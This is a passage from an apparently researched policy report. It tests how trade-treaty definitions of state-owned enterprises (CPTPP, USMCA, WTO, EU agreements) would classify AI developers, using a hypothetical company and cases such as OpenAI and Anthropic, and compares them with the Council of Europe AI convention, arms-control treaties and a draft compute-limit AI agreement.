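The main evidence is a State Council notice of July 2025, which extended 77 measures from free-trade zones to the rest of the country. The four that concern SOEs change how state agencies supervise mixed-ownership companies, require designated monopolies to trade on commercial terms, provide for compensation when companies supply public goods, and improve disclosure.

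Ma argues that it becomes easier to tell a commercial company from one with public functions when officials act as ordinary investors instead of administrators. That could help with the commercial-activities condition, but it would not change how many shares the state owns, so a company wholly owned by the Chinese state remains an SOE under the CPTPP. China could change a company's status much more easily through mixed-ownership reform, by selling enough shares to private investors to fall below half on all three measures.

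Ma also identifies a gap in Chinese law that the CPTPP's rules on assistance would expose. China's fair competition review, which checks official measures for harm to competition, covers subsidies from government authorities but not those from SOEs or those that affect foreign markets. Ma proposes a new review of cross-border subsidies that would normally take 60 days and at most 120. Reviewers could demand more information when a company had received more than a set amount, such as 400 million yuan over three years.

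If China joined the CPTPP, other governments would avoid much of the work that Commerce did for DS437. They could show that a wholly state-owned company is an SOE without a general study of the Chinese economy. For companies in which the state holds a minority stake, they would face some of the same difficulties as Commerce. A Communist Party committee might effectively choose most of such a company's directors. The company would then be an SOE if the Party's choices count as appointments by the Chinese state, but Chapter 17 does not settle whether they do.

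The first hard test of the definition will probably come from the new applicants. State investment funds in the United Arab Emirates own large commercial companies, and the Emirati government may well ask for terms like Singapore's. The members would then have to decide how much proof they want that a fund does not direct the companies it owns before they exempt those companies.

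## The USMCA's test for control through minority and indirect holdings

The CPTPP's fixed thresholds miss most companies that a government controls with less than half of the shares. The United States, Mexico and Canada narrowed that gap in the USMCA, which they signed in November 2018 and which took effect in July 2020. *論《美國－墨西哥－加拿大協定》國營企業專章若干重要規範* (劉, 2018) compares the two texts and finds that the USMCA copied most of its SOE chapter from the CPTPP but widened the definition of an SOE.

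Article 22.1, reproduced in the International Trade Administration's *State-Owned Enterprises and Designated Monopolies*, keeps the condition that an SOE must be mainly engaged in commercial activities. The government must also have at least one of the following:

- (a) direct or indirect ownership of more than half of the share capital;
- (b) control of more than half of the votes, through direct or indirect ownership interests;
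- (c) the power to control the company by means of some other stake, "including indirect or minority ownership";
- (d) the power to appoint most of the board.

The CPTPP has no equivalent of paragraph (c), and it counts share capital only if the government owns it directly. Footnote 7 of the USMCA chapter defines "indirectly", and footnote 8 explains the power to control.

### Ownership through a chain of companies

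Under footnote 7, a government owns part of a company indirectly if it holds the stake through one or more of its state enterprises. A state enterprise is an enterprise that a government owns, or controls through ownership interests. It does not have to sell anything, so an investment fund or a shell company can qualify. At each level of the chain, the state enterprise must own or control the next company, either alone or together with other state enterprises.

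Suppose a wholly state-owned fund owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which owns 60 per cent of Tarnbrook, the hypothetical AI company. Every share has one vote. The state's economic share of Tarnbrook is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent, which is the share of Tarnbrook's dividends the fund would receive if the holding company passed on all it received.

Tarnbrook is almost certainly an SOE under the USMCA. The state controls the holding company, which casts 60 per cent of Tarnbrook's votes, so paragraph (b) applies. Paragraph (a) probably applies too, even though multiplying the percentages gives the state only 36 per cent. Footnote 7 requires ownership or control at each level, and this condition would have little purpose if officials simply multiplied the percentages. The disclosure rules support this reading, because a government asked about an SOE by another member must disclose the percentage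 of shares that it and its state enterprises "cumulatively own", which for Tarnbrook is 60.

Tarnbrook would probably also be a state-owned enterprise under the CPTPP, but only because of the votes. The state owns no Tarnbrook shares directly, so Tarnbrook does not meet the test for share capital. The test for votes requires control "through ownership interests" and does not say that these must be direct, so the holding company's 60 per cent should count.

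If the holding company's shares in Tarnbrook carry no votes and the founder picks the board, Tarnbrook is still an SOE under the USMCA, because the state indirectly owns most of its capital, but it is not one under the CPTPP. The CPTPP would cover Tarnbrook if the treasury held the same non-voting shares directly, so a government could avoid that treaty's share-capital test by holding the shares through another company.

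The state's economic share is a poor guide to whether a company is an SOE under the USMCA. If the state holds Tarnbrook through four links of 60 per cent each, its economic share is only 13 per cent, but it controls every company in the chain, so Tarnbrook is an SOE. If the state's fund instead owns 40 per cent of a holding company that a private investor controls, and the holding company owns 90 per cent of Tarnbrook, the state's economic share is 36 per cent, but Tarnbrook is private because the state does not control the holding company.

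State ownership is often indirect and split among several shareholders. The OECD's *How preferential trade agreements address market distortions from state enterprises* uses a database of manufacturers' owners from 2005 to 2024. Most of the companies in it with at least 25 per cent state ownership had both several state shareholders and at least one intermediate company between them and the state.

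### Power to control through a smaller stake

Paragraph (c) covers companies in which the state holds less than half of the shares and votes. Under footnote 8, an official has to establish the following:

| Wording of footnote 8 | What it means for an official |
|---|---|
| The government "can determine or direct" | Having the power is enough, and the government need not have used it |
| "important matters affecting the enterprise" | Examples are major spending, share issues, large debt offerings, restructuring, mergers and dissolution |
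| "through an ownership interest" | The stake can be any size, and the government can hold it through other companies |
| "excluding minority shareholder protections" | Rights that merely protect a small investor do not count |
| "all relevant legal and factual elements" | The official decides case by case, looking at how the company works in practice as well as at its documents |

The word "can" in footnote 8 means that the ability to control an enterprise is enough under the USMCA, as the United States had unsuccessfully argued it should be at the WTO. The Turkish agency with a veto over the steelmaker Erdemir would not need to have used it to meet this test, provided that the veto came with a shareholding and was more than a minority protection.

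That second condition is the hardest part of the footnote. Small investors often ask for a veto over new share issues, because new shares dilute their stake. But the footnote lists the power to determine share issues as an example of control. The same veto could therefore count as a protection or as a sign of control, and the treaty has no rule for telling them apart. An official would probably have to ask whether the right protects the value of the state's investment or helps the state run the company.

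Suppose the state owns 30 per cent of Tarnbrook, the founder 45 per cent and private funds 25 per cent. Under the CPTPP, Tarnbrook is private unless the state can appoint most of the board.

Under the USMCA, the official has to look further, but the shares alone do not give the state control. If everyone votes, the state needs the support of more than four-fifths of the private funds' shares to win a majority, while the founder needs just over one-fifth. The state could still block some decisions with its 30 per cent, such as mergers if company law requires a three-quarters majority for them. This looks like an ordinary minority protection. If it counted as control, anyone with slightly more than a quarter of the shares would control the company.

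The answer changes if the state fund has a shareholders' agreement that bars Tarnbrook from adopting a budget or starting a training run costing more than $50 million without the fund's approval. The state could then decide whether the company trains a large model, which is a major expenditure and arguably its most important commercial decision. There would be a good case for calling Tarnbrook an SOE even if the fund had approved every request. The founder could reply that a veto lets the fund stop a project but not start one, and that "determine or direct" may require more. A veto over the whole budget is harder to dismiss, because management would have to negotiate its plans with the fund each year.

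### Two provincial funds

Now suppose the founder has sold their shares. Two provincial funds each own 15 per cent of Tarnbrook, and thousands of small investors own the other 70 per cent. The funds together own well under half, so the CPTPP does not cover Tarnbrook, at least if officials count only formal shareholdings and voting rights.

Under the USMCA, the provinces' holdings almost certainly count as the country's. An annex exempts companies owned or controlled by a province or state from some of the chapter's duties, which would hardly be necessary if the definition excluded them. The funds' combined 30 per cent could also be enough for control in practice. If the only other votes come from small investors who own 25 per cent of the company, the funds cast about 55 per cent of the votes and can win any simple-majority vote.

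They can do so only if they vote together, because a fund that votes alone has 15 of 55 votes, or 27 per cent. Footnote 7 expressly allows officials to combine state enterprises when they trace a chain, but footnote 8 does not specify whether two minority holders must coordinate before the state "holds" the power. The case for control would be strong if there were evidence that the central government instructs both funds or that they have a voting agreement. It would be much weaker if the provinces were competing to attract Tarnbrook's next data centre.

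Even if Tarnbrook is an SOE, it may have few duties. Under the annex reproduced in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, Canada and Mexico need not list companies that their provinces or states own or control, or require them to buy and sell on commercial terms. The three governments promised that within six months of the agreement taking effect, they would start talks on extending the rules. They also promised to meet every quarter and try to finish within three years, by mid-2023.

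### Control that comes without shares

Paragraph (c) still depends on shares. If a law lets the industry minister dismiss Tarnbrook's chief executive and choose which models it trains, but the state owns no shares, the company is private under the USMCA, as under the CPTPP. The same is true if a defence ministry buys 80 per cent of Tarnbrook's computing time and uses the contract to dictate the company's plans, or if a ruling party's committee inside the company makes the main decisions. Paragraph (d), however, does not mention ownership, so a law that lets a minister appoint most of the directors is enough to make the company a state-owned enterprise.

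劉 supports paragraph (c) partly because a government with a minority stake can ally itself with other large shareholders, who may also follow its wishes for fear of political retaliation. The argument about alliances fits footnote 8 well, but the one about fear is harder to fit, because a government can investigate shareholders or withdraw their licences whether or not it owns any shares. A complaining government would have to show that the state controls the company *through* its stake, and a panel might conclude that the stake made no difference.

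The chapter also partly covers government pressure on private companies. If a government entrusts or directs a company that is not an SOE to give money or cheap goods to an SOE, the treaty treats the government as giving the assistance indirectly. The WTO has a similar rule on entrustment.

Being an SOE also has harsher consequences under the USMCA than under the CPTPP. The newer treaty bans three kinds of assistance outright, without proof that they harmed another member:

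- loans or guarantees from state companies to an SOE that could not borrow commercially;
- help for an insolvent or nearly insolvent SOE that has no credible restructuring plan;
- conversion of an SOE's debt into shares on terms that a private investor would not normally accept.

But the bans apply only to SOEs that mainly make or sell goods other than electricity. A developer that sells access to its models probably supplies a service, so a state bank could lend to it under the ordinary rules, which require proof of harm.

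The chapter's articles on scope and exceptions omit the CPTPP's general exemption for sovereign wealth funds, but they largely exempt independent pension funds and the companies these funds own or control. Under a footnote, having government officials on a pension fund's board does not by itself prove that the government directs the fund's investments. The WTO panel took a similar view of the officers on the governing bodies of OYAK, the Turkish military pension fund. The chapter's revenue threshold started at 175 million SDRs, compared with the CPTPP's 200 million.

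### How other agreements define control

The OECD sorts trade agreements' definitions of state-owned enterprises into four types. The simplest covers any enterprise that a government owns or controls through ownership interests. The CPTPP and the USMCA match two others, and the last type adds a legal power to direct the company. The table applies five actual definitions to two of the cases above. In the founder case, the state owns 30 per cent, the founder owns 45 per cent and no shareholders' agreement gives the state extra rights.

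| Agreement | How it can cover a company that is less than half state-owned | State has 30%, founder has 45% | State has no shares, but a minister can choose the models by law |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Power to appoint most of the board | Private | Private |
| USMCA | The same, or power to control through any ownership interest | Probably private | Private |
| EU–Viet Nam | Power to appoint most of the board, or control over strategic decisions | Probably private | Probably an SOE |
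| EU–New Zealand | All the USMCA's routes, plus power to direct the company under national law | Probably private | Probably an SOE |
| US–Singapore | "Effective influence" over the company | Depends on evidence | Probably covered |

The EU–Viet Nam text, *State Owned Enterprises, Enterprises Granted Special Rights or Privileges and Monopolies*, covers a company if a government "can exercise control over the strategic decisions of the enterprise". It does not require the government to own shares, and it does not define a strategic decision. For an AI company, strategic decisions would presumably include whether to train a larger model. The test would cover Tarnbrook, whose models a minister chooses, but it might also cover any company that needs a regulator's approval for every large training run. A country's whole AI industry could then count as state-owned.

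The agreement between the EU and New Zealand, reproduced in MFAT's *State-Owned Enterprises*, has one paragraph on control through a minority stake, similar to the USMCA's, and another on a government that "has the power to direct the actions of the enterprise" or has an equivalent level of control under its law. The power to direct sounds narrower than the power to approve or forbid, so it fits a minister who gives orders better than a safety regulator. But the text does not explicitly exclude regulation.

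The US–Singapore agreement, which took effect in 2004, has the most useful rule for cases with little evidence. Its "effective influence" test covers Singaporean companies in which the government and its enterprises hold more than half the votes, or can substantially influence the board, strategy or management. If they hold more than 20 per cent but no more than half, and this is the largest block of votes, the agreement presumes effective influence unless Singapore shows otherwise.

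This presumption would not arise in the founder case, because the founder has the largest block. It would arise if two state funds held 15 per cent each and nobody else held as much as 30 per cent. The government would then have to explain why the funds did not influence Tarnbrook, and it would have the voting records and correspondence to do so. But a passive investor can easily own the largest block of a widely held company, so some companies would have to disprove influence for which there was no evidence.

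The label "state-owned" can cause trouble in negotiations. The OECD notes that an investment agreement negotiated between the EU and China uses a similar definition but calls the companies "covered entities". It adds that listing the types of company does not presume that any exist in the EU or China. A government that objects to having its AI laboratories called state-owned might accept wording like this, which would have the same legal effect.

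### What governments can ask each other

Tests of actual control depend on information that usually only the company and its government have. The USMCA, like the CPTPP, requires members to list their SOEs and answer questions about the government's shareholdings, its special voting rights and the officials on the companies' boards.

The EU's agreements also require information about how a company is run. New Zealand, for example, must explain on request which departments monitor a company, what it must report to them, and what "rights and practices" they have in appointing, dismissing and paying its senior executives. These questions are better at detecting minority control, because the answers could show that a ministry with a 20 per cent stake has chosen every chief executive for a decade. However, governments may withhold confidential information if disclosing it would be inconsistent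 with their own law.

The OECD doubts that such questions will always get honest answers. Control can rest on informal habits that leave no public record, and a government may be unwilling to describe practices that break its own company law. Formal share classes are easier to check, but they do not seem to be the main way governments hide control. Chinese law has allowed some technology companies to list shares with unequal votes on Shanghai's STAR market since 2019, but only eight had done so by the end of 2023, and the extra votes usually go to founders.

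Governments also have not tried these rules where they would matter most. According to the OECD, no trade agreement that China or any Gulf state has concluded contains a dedicated set of rules on SOEs. The EU, which has pressed for such rules, funded the OECD study, but this finding is easy to check against the agreements.

### How governments have used the chapter

David Gantz, a trade lawyer at Rice University's Baker Institute, welcomed the USMCA's definition in 2020, saying that "such bright-line rules make much more sense" than the WTO's vague term "public body", according to Rice University's *Watch for trade deal's impact on state-owned businesses, says Baker Institute expert*. "Bright-line" fairly describes the 50 per cent thresholds, but not paragraph (c). An official who applies footnote 8 has to weigh all the legal and factual evidence about a company, much as an investigating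 authority does under WTO rules, but has to establish only control and not governmental authority.

No panel is publicly known to have interpreted either footnote. In practice, the chapter has mattered most in the dispute over Mexico's state oil company, Pemex, and its state electricity company, CFE. Gantz saw no evidence in 2020 that Pemex's expansion broke the rules. The United States and Canada began formal consultations with Mexico over energy in 2022, and the American request relied partly on the SOE chapter. The talks failed, according to a 2026 energy report published by Mexico's mining chamber, Camimex. USTR again complained in its 2026 report on trade barriers that Mexican law favours the two companies, according to Mexico News Daily's *US accuses Mexico of shutting out US energy companies* (2026). Mexico says its regulations comply with the agreement, according to OPIS's *Energy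 Barriers in Mexico Raise Concerns Ahead of USMCA Review*.

Both companies belong to the Mexican state, so this dispute does not test the rules on minority control. A newer Mexican law could test the rule on ownership chains. Since March 2025, it has required CFE to hold a 54 per cent share in mixed-investment projects, according to Mexico Business News' *US Flags Payments, Energy Barriers Ahead of USMCA Review* (2026). If the partners set up a company for a project and CFE takes 54 per cent of its shares, the Mexican state indirectly owns most of that company, so the company meets paragraph (a).

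Mexico also changed its constitution in October 2024 to reclassify Pemex and CFE as public enterprises. The change does not affect who owns them, but if Mexico required either company to serve the public without seeking a profit, it could argue that the company no longer met the commercial-activities condition and so was no longer an SOE.

### The 2026 joint review

The USMCA required its members to review it on 1 July 2026, six years after it took effect, and decide whether to extend it for another 16 years. Mexico and Canada wanted to extend it, but the United States refused to renew it "in its current form", according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026).

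The refusal did not change the SOE chapter. According to White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026), all the agreement's obligations remain in force until 1 July 2036, the members must now hold a review every year, and the three heads of government can extend it at any time by confirming the extension in writing. A Mexican or Canadian company that meets footnote 8 is still an SOE, but firms planning investments beyond 2036 cannot be sure that the definition will still apply.

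State companies do not appear to be a main subject of the negotiations. White & Case's list of topics for the first two US–Mexico rounds includes car parts, steel, economic security, agriculture, labour and the environment, but not state companies. They may have come up indirectly through energy, since *EU y México debatirán sobre agricultura y energía* (González, 2026) reported that the second round would focus on agriculture and energy. Relations with Canada have centred on tariffs, and by November the United States was charging 50 per cent on about $20 billion of Canadian goods, according to *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (Mendoza, 2026).

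The next review gives companies and governments a chance to bring up the definition. In October, USTR asked for public comments by 12 January 2027 on how the agreement is working and whether members are complying with it (Neuffer, 2026, *USTR initiates next stage of USMCA review*).

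## How AI and arms-control treaties treat public and private actors

The CPTPP and the USMCA define state-owned enterprises in order to regulate how they trade. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024), which opened for signature in September 2024, also separates public actors from private ones, but its purpose is to protect people from harm, and it does not use shareholding to make the distinction. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 European states and is separate from the EU. The convention covers activities at any stage of an AI system's life that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

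Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention sets stricter rules for AI work done by or for public authorities. Each member government must apply the convention, including principles such as transparency, accountability and non-discrimination, to its public authorities' AI work and to work that private actors do on their behalf. For all other private actors, a government need only "address risks and impacts" in line with the convention's purpose. It can apply the same principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. It may change its declaration at any time.

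The second option is loose, because a government may rely on administrative or even voluntary measures, according to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty. A company selling a chatbot to the public might therefore face only a voluntary code, while a welfare ministry that sorts benefit claims with AI has to meet the convention's standards. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, finds the two options hard to tell apart.

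The June 2022 draft of the Council of Europe's AI convention applied to AI activities whether public or private actors carried them out, but negotiators removed that wording in July 2023. Some critics blamed the participation of non-European states such as the United States for weakening the text, but outsiders cannot check this because the negotiating records are closed. A committee of the Council's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) regretted the unequal treatment of public and private actors and wanted member states to apply the convention fully to private actors when they ratified it.

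### What counts as a public authority

The convention does not define "public authority", but its explanatory report does. The term covers "any entity of public law of any kind or any level", from a ministry to a town council. It also covers "any private person when exercising prerogatives of official authority".

Many legal systems distinguish bodies that exist under public law, such as a city council, from companies formed under ordinary company law. A steelmaker formed under company law would probably be a private actor under the convention even if the state owned all of it. Majority state ownership is not enough to make a company a public body under the WTO test either, but that test lets an investigator look past the company's legal form, which matters a good deal under the convention.

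The other big difference is that the WTO test treats all of a public body's conduct as the state's. The convention uses the word "when", so it treats a private company as a public authority only while the company is using official powers. The table compares the two approaches in five situations involving Tarnbrook, the hypothetical AI company.

| Situation | Council of Europe convention | WTO test |
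|---|---|---|
| Tarnbrook issues the safety certificates that hospitals need | The convention applies fully to the certificates, but not to the models Tarnbrook trains | Tarnbrook may be a public body, and all its conduct would then count |
| The state owns all of Tarnbrook, an ordinary company that sells a chatbot | Probably a private actor | Ownership alone does not make it a public body |
| Tarnbrook runs an AI tutor for schools under a contract with the education ministry | The convention applies fully to that work | The contract alone does not make it a public body |
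| Tarnbrook was set up by statute as a public-law institute and sells computing time | Probably a public authority in everything it does | The statute is evidence, but an investigator must look at its powers and functions |
| Tarnbrook builds targeting software for the army | Outside the convention | Army work alone does not make it a public body |

The convention would probably treat the Chinese banks that Commerce classed as public bodies in DS379 differently. Any bank can lend money, so a bank does not use official power when it scores loan applicants with AI. The convention would apply fully to its scoring system only if the bank were an entity of public law, or if a public authority had delegated the task to it or directed it to act.

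The explanatory report interprets acting on a public authority's behalf broadly, to include work under a contract with the authority, the private provision of public services, and procurement. This is wider than entrustment or direction in WTO law, but it is unclear which activities procurement covers. If a ministry buys the standard version of Tarnbrook's chatbot, the convention plainly covers the ministry's use of it. It would be odd if the purchase also turned the model's training, done two years earlier for the general market, into work on the ministry's behalf, but the report does not rule this out.

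Stoyanova reads Article 3 as following the International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility, which China relied on in DS379. On this reading, public authorities correspond to organs of the state, and private actors working on their behalf to entities that exercise governmental authority or act on the state's instructions. Stoyanova warns that people may disagree about what "acting on behalf", "official authority" and delegation mean. One approach is to treat as public whatever the state has historically done. This works tolerably well for prisons and schools, but hardly at all for training language models, which states have not historically done.

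### Defence, national security and research

Article 3 excludes three kinds of work from the convention or lets governments exclude them. None of these exclusions depends on who owns the developer.

The convention does not cover national defence. The drafters took this wording from the Council of Europe's statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's remit.

A government is "not required" to apply the convention to activities related to its national security, though it must still respect international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions. According to the explanatory report, this holds "regardless of the type of entities" doing the work, so an intelligence agency and a company working for it get the same treatment. The exclusion covers an activity only as far as it relates to national security. If a system has both security and civilian uses, the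 convention still applies to the civilian ones.

That rule is easy to apply to uses of a finished system. If spies use Tarnbrook's model to sort intercepted messages and hospitals use it to write discharge letters, the convention covers the letters. The rule is much harder to apply to the training run that produced the model, because no part of the computation can be assigned to either use.

The third exclusion covers research and development on systems not yet made available for use, unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to the explanatory report, once a system is released, its design and development should in principle comply with the treaty too. The exclusion is reasonable for a human-rights treaty, since an unreleased model is seldom used to make decisions about people. It would not work in a treaty about dangerous capabilities,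 because a state laboratory or a company could build a very capable system and keep it in-house indefinitely.

### One ratification

The convention is not yet in force. The Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026 and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention will enter into force three to four months after its fifth ratification, provided at least three of the five are from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the remaining four must come from member states such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, which have signed. The United States signed in 2024 but has not ratified, and China has not signed.

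By October, three signatories had made declarations about private actors:

- The EU will apply the convention's principles to private actors that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU, by enforcing its own AI Act.
- Norway will apply the principles to private actors directly.
- Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures" and has not specified them.

If the convention takes effect, each government will initially classify its own developers. Within two years of joining, and regularly after that, it must report on how it treats both groups. It must also set up an independent mechanism to oversee compliance. The convention has no court or panel, and governments are to settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice. By contrast, an exporting government in a WTO case can make the other side defend its classification before a panel.

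Calling a developer private also places little burden on a government, because its duties towards private actors are flexible. The label would matter far more in a treaty that set strict limits on only public or only private actors.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Arms-control negotiators have mostly avoided classifying actors as public or private, and have instead attached duties to an activity or a material, whoever is responsible for it. Under Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, each state promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Article VII requires each state to forbid everyone on its territory to do what the convention forbids the state to do, to pass criminal laws to that effect, and to apply those laws to its own nationals abroad.

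A ministry, a state company and a private company therefore face the same prohibition. Because the prohibition does not depend on shares or board seats, an ownership change like the one at DeepSeek in 2026 would not alter anyone's duties.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, ownership, control and function can still matter after a suspected breach. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, made sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. If the convention had been in force, Japan would have been at fault only if it had failed to outlaw such weapons or to enforce the law. Had an army laboratory made the sarin, Japan would have broken Article I directly. Deciding between these two kinds of fault still requires asking whether the people involved were acting for the state, but only after a suspected breach and not in advance for every chemical company.

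Many chemicals have both peaceful and hostile uses, so the Chemical Weapons Convention regulates them by purpose and quantity. Phosgene, for example, was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Governments must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and international inspectors may visit plants that make more than 200 tonnes. The same thresholds apply to state and private plants.

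The Chemical Weapons Convention also binds armed forces. Governments that possessed chemical weapons had to declare and destroy them, and the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. Military laboratories may still make small amounts of the most dangerous agents to test protective equipment. A member that suspects cheating can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, including military bases, though the inspected state may shield unrelated secrets. These rules apply to public and private sites alike, but governments have been reluctant to use challenge inspections, the convention's strongest tool, against one another. No government requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

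### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, a state without nuclear weapons must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of all the uranium, plutonium and similar material in its peaceful nuclear activities, whether an electricity company or a state laboratory holds it. The government keeps accounts of the material, and inspectors check them against what is in the reactors and stores. In the EU, enriched uranium formally belongs to Euratom, the European atomic energy community, while power companies have the right to use it, so legal title would be a poor guide to whether the user is public or private.

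The treaty instead distinguishes between states. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which tested nuclear weapons before 1967, may keep them. They accept inspections under voluntary agreements. The American agreement, in force since 1980, lets the IAEA choose from a list of facilities that excludes those the US government decides have direct national security significance. The IAEA inspects only a small part of the facilities the five states offer.

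The IAEA's standard agreement allows states without nuclear weapons to take nuclear material out of safeguards for military purposes other than weapons or explosives, such as submarine propulsion. They must first make an arrangement with the agency, which remains informed of the total amount. This clause now matters in practice because Australia and Brazil plan to have nuclear-powered submarines.

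The safeguards system distinguishes between public and private work in one respect. In 1997 the IAEA drew up an additional protocol after inspectors had missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Under the protocol, a government must report research on the nuclear fuel cycle that it funds, specifically authorises or controls, or that others carry out on its behalf, even when no nuclear material is involved. It need only make every reasonable effort to report other private research, and only in sensitive fields such as enrichment.

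The protocol's test for state involvement is much broader than the WTO's, because government funding alone is enough. A treasury grant for a single project at Tarnbrook would meet the test for that project without making the company part of the state. The distinction affects how hard a government must work to get information about an activity, which makes sense because officials know what they pay for but may not know what a private laboratory is doing. It does not affect what anyone may do with nuclear material.

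### A draft AI treaty based on computing power

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, have drafted an AI agreement that works more like these arms-control treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the development of AI far more capable than people. The agreement's limits depend on the size of a training run, measured in FLOP (basic arithmetic operations).

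| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

These limits are strict enough that a new training run the size of DeepSeek R1's, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would be illegal for a company, a university or an army.

The proposed inspectors would monitor chips, and nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second in practice, 16 of them would need roughly a week to reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore cross the lower threshold undetected.

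The protection weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years it would have fallen by a factor of 243, so a run of about 4 × 10^21 FLOP could match one of 10^24 today. That is below both thresholds, and the 16 chips could do it in three days. The coalition could lower the thresholds, but eventually it would have to monitor ordinary computers.

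The draft would therefore also restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence. The coalition would check compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and whistleblower protections. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

A rule that treats public and private owners alike is harder to apply evenly to researchers than to chips. A chip has a location and uses electricity whether a ministry or a company owns it. Inspectors can ask to interview a company's researchers, and the company's government can compel it to cooperate. But researchers in a defence laboratory may have sworn to keep their work secret, and the government under suspicion would have to release them from that oath.

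### A state's own military programmes

Under an owner-neutral rule, Tarnbrook's training runs would face the same limit when the pension fund owned it, when the minister picked its models and after it became private. Its government could not free it from the limit by buying shares or avoid responsibility for a breach by selling them. Inspectors would not have to study every developer's board minutes to know which rules applied. For an agreement about dangerous capabilities, this is a large advantage over the trade treaties.

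Negotiators would still have to decide how to treat a government's own military AI. They could exempt military work by purpose, as the Council of Europe did with defence and the nuclear powers did with their weapons facilities. A company could then do work for the army that it could not do for itself, and officials would have to decide which projects are military. That may be easier than deciding which companies belong to the state, but it is difficult with a general-purpose model. Unlike uranium in a submarine reactor, one model can serve the army and the public at the same time.

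Copying also makes AI models harder to track than uranium. When uranium leaves a civilian store, the accounts no longer balance and inspectors can ask where it went. An army can copy a civilian model in an afternoon without leaving any gap in the records. An exempt military laboratory can pass a model to a company just as easily. Limits on training runs deal with this better than limits on finished models, but only if they also cover military computers.

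Scher and colleagues list secret state-backed projects inside the coalition, along with countries outside it, as ways the agreement might fail. They would support independent verification by the United States and China and allow responses ranging from diplomacy and sanctions to measures that disrupt a project. This approach could work against a small country, but it is much less convincing if the secret project belongs to one of the two governments that lead the coalition, because those governments would be the first members of the council that runs it.

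A government can prosecute a company that breaks a training limit, but it is unlikely to prosecute its own defence ministry. Foreign governments would therefore need more access to state programmes than to private ones, even if both had identical duties, but governments are least willing to give access to state programmes.

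## Six AI developers under the trade-law tests

Rules that bind every developer alike would spare officials from classifying anyone, but negotiators may still want an owner-based exemption. They would then need a way to tell state developers from private ones. Trade law offers five:

- the CPTPP counts the state's shares, votes and board appointments in a commercial company;
- the USMCA adds control through smaller or indirect stakes;
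- WTO panels ask whether an entity holds governmental authority;
- the US Department of Commerce sorts Chinese companies into three classes, mainly by the size of the state's stake;
- one Appellate Body member proposed in 2019 to ask whether the government is able to control the entity.

Trade lawyers have applied these tests to steelmakers, banks and mines, and *The “public body” enquiry in WTO disputes* (2022) looks at partly privatised companies. Nobody appears to have published a study applying them to AI developers, so the six classifications below are original, and no panel has checked them. They assume that each developer's home country belongs to both trade agreements, although the United States belongs only to the USMCA, and China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates belong to neither.

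### OpenAI

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, changed its structure in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation then held 26 per cent of the operating company, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints every director and can replace them at any time.

The American government has no part in OpenAI's ownership or control, so the company is private under both trade agreements. One director, Paul Nakasone, is a retired army general, but the panel in the Turkish case gave little weight even to serving officers. Some investors are foreign state funds, such as Abu Dhabi's MGX. Their exact stakes are not public, but they cannot choose the board.

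The US government may want its own stakes in AI companies. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that President Trump planned to discuss public ownership with AI companies. He had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, it reported, but no legal mechanism existed for AI. A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a 5 per cent government stake in each leading company.

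A 5 per cent government stake would not change OpenAI's status. The 50 per cent stake that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted would also fall just short of the CPTPP's ownership threshold, and the Foundation would still pick the board. An official would have a stronger case for classifying OpenAI as state-owned under the USMCA, because with half the votes the government could block any merger or share issue that needed shareholders' approval.

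Anthropic, a rival American developer, separates ownership of capital from control. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock-market listing, describes a single share, with no claim on profits, that gives a company owned by the founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. A separate trust elects most of the directors. If a government bought most of Anthropic's other shares, it would own most of the capital, which would make Anthropic an SOE under the CPTPP, but it could neither outvote the founders nor choose the board.

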